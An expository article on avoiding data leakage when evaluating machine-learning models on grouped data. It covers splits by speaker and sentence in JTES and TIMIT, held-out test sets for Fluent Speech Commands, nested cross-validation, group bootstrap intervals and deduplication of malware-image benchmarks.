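All these functions take one group label per sample, which is not enough when speakers and sentences can both leak between training and test sets. In a dataset like JTES, where every speaker reads every sentence, testing only on new speakers and new sentences requires leaving some samples out of both sets.

With S speakers and T sentences, a researcher who holds out s speakers and t sentences gets

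test samples = s × t

training samples = (S − s) × (T − t)

unused samples = s × (T − t) + (S − s) × t.

JTES has 20,000 recordings, covering 100 speakers and 200 sentences. Holding out ten speakers and ten sentences per emotion (40 sentences in all) divides the recordings as follows.

| | 160 training sentences | 40 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 90 training speakers | 14,400 for training | 3,600 unused |
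| 10 test speakers | 1,600 unused | 400 for testing |

The number of unused samples rises quickly with the share of speakers and sentences held out. Holding out 20% of each leaves 64% of the samples for training, 4% for testing and 32% unused. A validation set with its own speakers and sentences leaves even more unused. Kuge and colleagues' split of JTES has 9,600 recordings for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing, which leaves 9,600 unused.

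Rotating the test folds makes use of the recordings that a single split leaves out. A researcher can run a grouped k-fold on the speakers and another on the sentences, then pair each speaker fold with each sentence fold. For each pair, the test set is the recordings in both folds, and the training set is the recordings in neither. Ten speaker folds and five sentence folds give 50 models, and every JTES recording is in exactly one test set. The sentence folds should come from StratifiedGroupKFold, because each JTES sentence belongs to one emotion.

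### Sentences that everyone reads

If only a few sentences link the speakers, dropping those sentences is simpler. Researchers have long done this with TIMIT, a collection of American English recordings for developing speech recognisers. According to NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the documentation on the disc, 630 people each read ten sentences. Everyone read the same two sentences to bring out differences in dialect, such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". Another five came from a list of 450 sentences, each read by seven people, and the last three were different for every speaker.

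Every speaker read the two dialect sentences, so those sentences link all the speakers together. Without them, the speakers fall into small clusters, and the suggested test set keeps each cluster whole. Its designers picked 24 people, two men and one woman from each of eight dialect regions, then added everyone who had read any of the same shared sentences. The total came to 168, or seven times 24, which suggests that each cluster is seven people who read the same five sentences. The test set leaves out the dialect sentences, so it has 1,344 recordings, eight per speaker, and no sentence appears in both training and test.

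The habit probably comes from this test set. Most researchers drop the dialect sentences from the training data as well, which removes 1,260 of the 6,300 recordings. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996) does this and trains on 3,696 of the remaining 5,040. But the disc still has the dialect sentences in both its training and test folders. Someone who loads both folders in full would test on 336 readings of the two dialect sentences, which have 924 readings in the training data.

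### One test set of new speakers and one of new sentences

The recordings that a two-factor split leaves unused can also serve as test sets. In the JTES example, 1,600 of them pair new speakers with sentences from the training set, and 3,600 pair speakers from the training set with new sentences. The same trained model can be scored on each set, so differences in training data cannot explain a gap between the scores.

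Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, built separate test sets of these two kinds for Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of spoken instructions for a home assistant. A model has to turn "Turn on the lights in the kitchen" into an action (activate), an object (lights) and a location (kitchen). The dataset has 30,043 recordings of 248 sentences by 77 speakers, according to Lugosch, Meyer and colleagues (2019) in *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models*. The 77 are probably only the training speakers, because Lugosch and colleagues trained a model on all 77 and the official test set has different speakers. Every sentence in that test set also occurs in the training data.

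Arora and colleagues chose the test sets by coordinate ascent, a method that improves a solution by changing one part at a time. Here, each part is a block of recordings, and the algorithm decides which blocks to assign to the test set. For the new-speaker set, it looks for speakers whose ages, genders, native languages and fluency match those in the training data. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

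D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)),

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of category i in the two sets. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so the researchers used a symmetrised version. The official split had a mismatch of 0.88 and the new one 0.01. For the new-sentence set, the algorithm matches the mix of commands and the length of the sentences instead.

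They also built a harder pair of test sets. One favours speakers whose words Google's speech recogniser often mistook for other words, and the other favours sentences that share few words and word pairs with the training sentences. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of one model that differ in how they use LibriSpeech pre-training.

| Version | Official test | New speakers | New sentences | Harder speakers | Harder sentences |
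|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 96.8% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| Pre-trained part frozen | 98.5% | 92.9% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 73.4% |
| Upper layers fine-tuned | 99.1% | 94.2% | 88.2% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 97.2% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 74.1% |

Pre-training helped mostly with unfamiliar wording. On new sentences, the version without pre-training scored 10.2 points below the one with all layers fine-tuned, but on new speakers the gap was only 1.9 points. The official test showed little of this benefit, with a gap of 0.4 points.

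The official test was also easier than a random split, where the four versions scored 1.4 to 2.3 points lower. All the test speakers are native English speakers, while the training data include other accents. Google's recogniser got 10.8% of words wrong for native speakers in this dataset and 27.8% for the others. A speaker-independent score can therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to leakage.

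The new-sentence scores depend on which sentences the algorithm holds out. The test set of 3,971 recordings has only around 33 sentences, with about 121 recordings of each. When Arora and colleagues rebuilt the split from different random starting points, these scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.0 points, which is small next to a 10-point gap. The scores on the harder sets are not suitable as forecasts, because the algorithm chose those speakers and sentences for being difficult.

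### Grouping the validation data

A group-aware test set gives an honest final score, but developers also need group-aware validation data, or they may pick a model that memorises. The usual procedure is nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the data into outer folds by group.
2. Divide each outer training set into inner folds, again by group.
3. Compare the candidate settings on the inner folds.
4. Retrain with the best setting on the whole outer training set, and score that model once on the outer test fold.

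With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten candidate settings, nested cross-validation takes 5 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 255 training runs. Even if the outer split is grouped, the inner folds can easily ignore the groups, because scikit-learn's grid search uses ordinary folds when the researcher specifies only the number of folds.

For a dataset like JTES, the inner split has to separate speakers and sentences too. Holding out nine of the 90 training speakers and 32 of the 160 training sentences would leave 10,368 of the 14,400 recordings to train on while comparing settings. The final model can train on all 14,400, provided nothing in step 4, such as when to stop training, depends on the outer test fold.

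*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents an R package that makes outer and inner folds by subject, laboratory batch, study or time. One of its examples shows that grouped folds can't prevent leakage from inputs computed with test labels. In simulated data from 40 people with three measurements each, a simple model had an AUC of 0.54 under a split by person. When Korkmaz added each person's average outcome as an input, the AUC rose to 0.92 with the same kind of split. Researchers have to use only the training data to compute any input based on labels, just as they have to augment data after the split.

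### Calculating uncertainty over groups

Researchers often report a 95% interval around a cross-validated score. They usually divide the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, then add and subtract 1.96 times the result. Roth found that, over about 1,800 datasets, such an interval contained the score on a large held-out half of the data only 55% of the time. The method treats the fold scores as independent, but any two of the five models share most of their training data. Leaving out the division by the square root raised the figure to about 87%.

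Those were tables whose rows Roth treated as independent. When samples come in groups, a calculation that counts every sample separately makes the interval narrower still. A standard approximation for the effective number of samples is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of test samples, m is the number per group, and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on two samples from the same group. The DAIC-WOZ experiment had 714 test segments from 38 speakers, or about 19 each. If ρ were 0.3, the segments would be worth about 113 independent ones, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 1.8.

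Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole groups, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Save the prediction for every test sample.
2. Draw groups from the test data at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Take all the samples of each group, and take them twice if the group comes up twice.
3. Calculate the score on the drawn samples.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

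To compare two models, the researcher scores both on the same draws and looks at the range of the difference. In JTES, the draws should cover sentences as well as speakers, because accuracy varies widely between sentences. The method fails when there are only a few groups. SAVEE's four speakers allow only 35 different draws, so it is better to report the four speakers' scores.

The resampling has to come after the predictions. If a researcher resamples the rows before running cross-validation, copies of the same row can land in both training and test folds. With five folds, about 55% of test rows would have an exact copy in training. This may explain a result in Roth's comparison of interval methods. Rerunning cross-validation on resampled data gave 95% intervals that contained the held-out score 67% of the time for logistic regression but only 22% for decision trees, which memorise rows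 easily. Roth attributes the difference to the instability of trees, but leaked copies would have the same effect.

### The effect of a smaller training set

A common objection to group-aware scores is that they fall because the model has less training data. Larson and Leach (2026) tested this in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, using images that show the bytes of malicious programs as grey pixels. The model has to sort the programs into families or types, and variants of one program often produce nearly identical images.

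Larson and Leach used perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar codes, to find and group near-duplicates. They kept one image per group, split those images into training and test sets, and retrained standard image classifiers. On five of seven datasets, one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, scored 3.7 to 10.5 points lower than under a random split. On the other two, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

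Deduplication had shrunk the training sets, so they ran a further experiment on the five datasets that had shown a drop. They kept the deduplicated test set, removed every copy of its images from the remaining data, and trained on everything left, including duplicates within the training data. This gave the model 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images as the deduplicated training set.

| Dataset | Random split | One image per group | Copies kept in training only |
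|---|---|---|---|
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.4% | 52.2% |

The extra images changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so the smaller number of images doesn't explain the drop. But the random split has a different test set from the other two columns, and deduplication changed the mix of classes. In MaleVis, for example, the share of the largest class rose from 12.9% to 29.4%. Larson and Leach therefore also compared test images within the random split, where the model and its training data stay the same. After they adjusted for the mix of classes, accuracy was 5 to 33 points lower on images without a near-copy in training than on images with one.

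Larson and Leach first tried a simpler control, a random training set of the same size as the deduplicated one. This control would have been misleading because it had fewer distinct images, and it did worse than the deduplicated set on four of the five datasets even though it could contain copies of test images. Training sets with the same number of samples can hold very different amounts of information, so researchers who match them by size should count groups as well as samples.

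Copies among the training images did little harm when the distinct images stayed the same, which suggests that researchers can leave these copies in the training set and keep one image from each group assigned to the test set. This preserves training data and stops a much-copied program from counting many times in the score.

The experiment does not settle the objection for speakers, because removing a speaker takes away a voice that the model can't learn from anyone else, while removing a copy of an image takes away almost no information. A learning curve is more useful here. The researcher trains on a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the training speakers, and tests on the same new speakers each time. If the score has levelled off, the model would gain little from the held-out speakers' data. If it is still rising, the group-aware score is probably too low for a product that will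 train on more people, and the slope gives a rough idea of how much.

### Which kinds of leakage change scores most

Checking for every kind of leakage takes time, so it helps to know which matter most. Roth deliberately introduced different kinds of leakage into up to 2,047 tabular datasets and compared each score with the score from a leak-free procedure. The table gives the average rise in AUC, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

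| Kind | What the researcher does wrong | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Computes scaling factors on the whole dataset | Less than 0.005 |
| Selection | Picks the best of ten model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Selection | Reports the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |
| Selection | Uses the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Memorisation | Leaves copies of 10% of the test rows in training | 0.013 to 0.026 for flexible models |
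| Boundary | Splits time-ordered data at random (14 datasets) | 0.023 |
| Boundary | Splits grouped data at random (one dataset) | 0.01 |

Selection comes out as the largest problem, but part of the 0.040 is a real gain, since choosing among ten configurations often finds a better model than the clean procedure, which picked one at random. Roth estimates that luck made up about 90% of the selection effect at the typical size of 1,900 rows and only about 8% at 100,000 rows. The 0.045 for random starting points shrank to 0.016 in a separate experiment with random forests. Both effects of luck fade as datasets grow.

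The ranking is probably different for speech and dialogue data, and Roth cautions against applying it to images, text or grouped data. Roth had only one grouped dataset, a table of advertising clicks, because most public tables have lost the columns that identify people. The copying experiment affected at most 30% of the test rows, whereas a random split of JTES affects every test recording. When samples share speakers or sentences, it makes sense to check the split first.

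Time order is also worth checking. Larson and Leach trained on the malware in MOTIF that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on later samples. Accuracy was 20.6%, against 45.4% for random splits of the same size. Only 2.3% of the later samples had a near-copy in training, compared with about 18% under the random splits, so the drop reflects both less leakage and the difficulty of recognising newer malware. Developers who will use a model on future data need the lower figure, whichever cause is larger.
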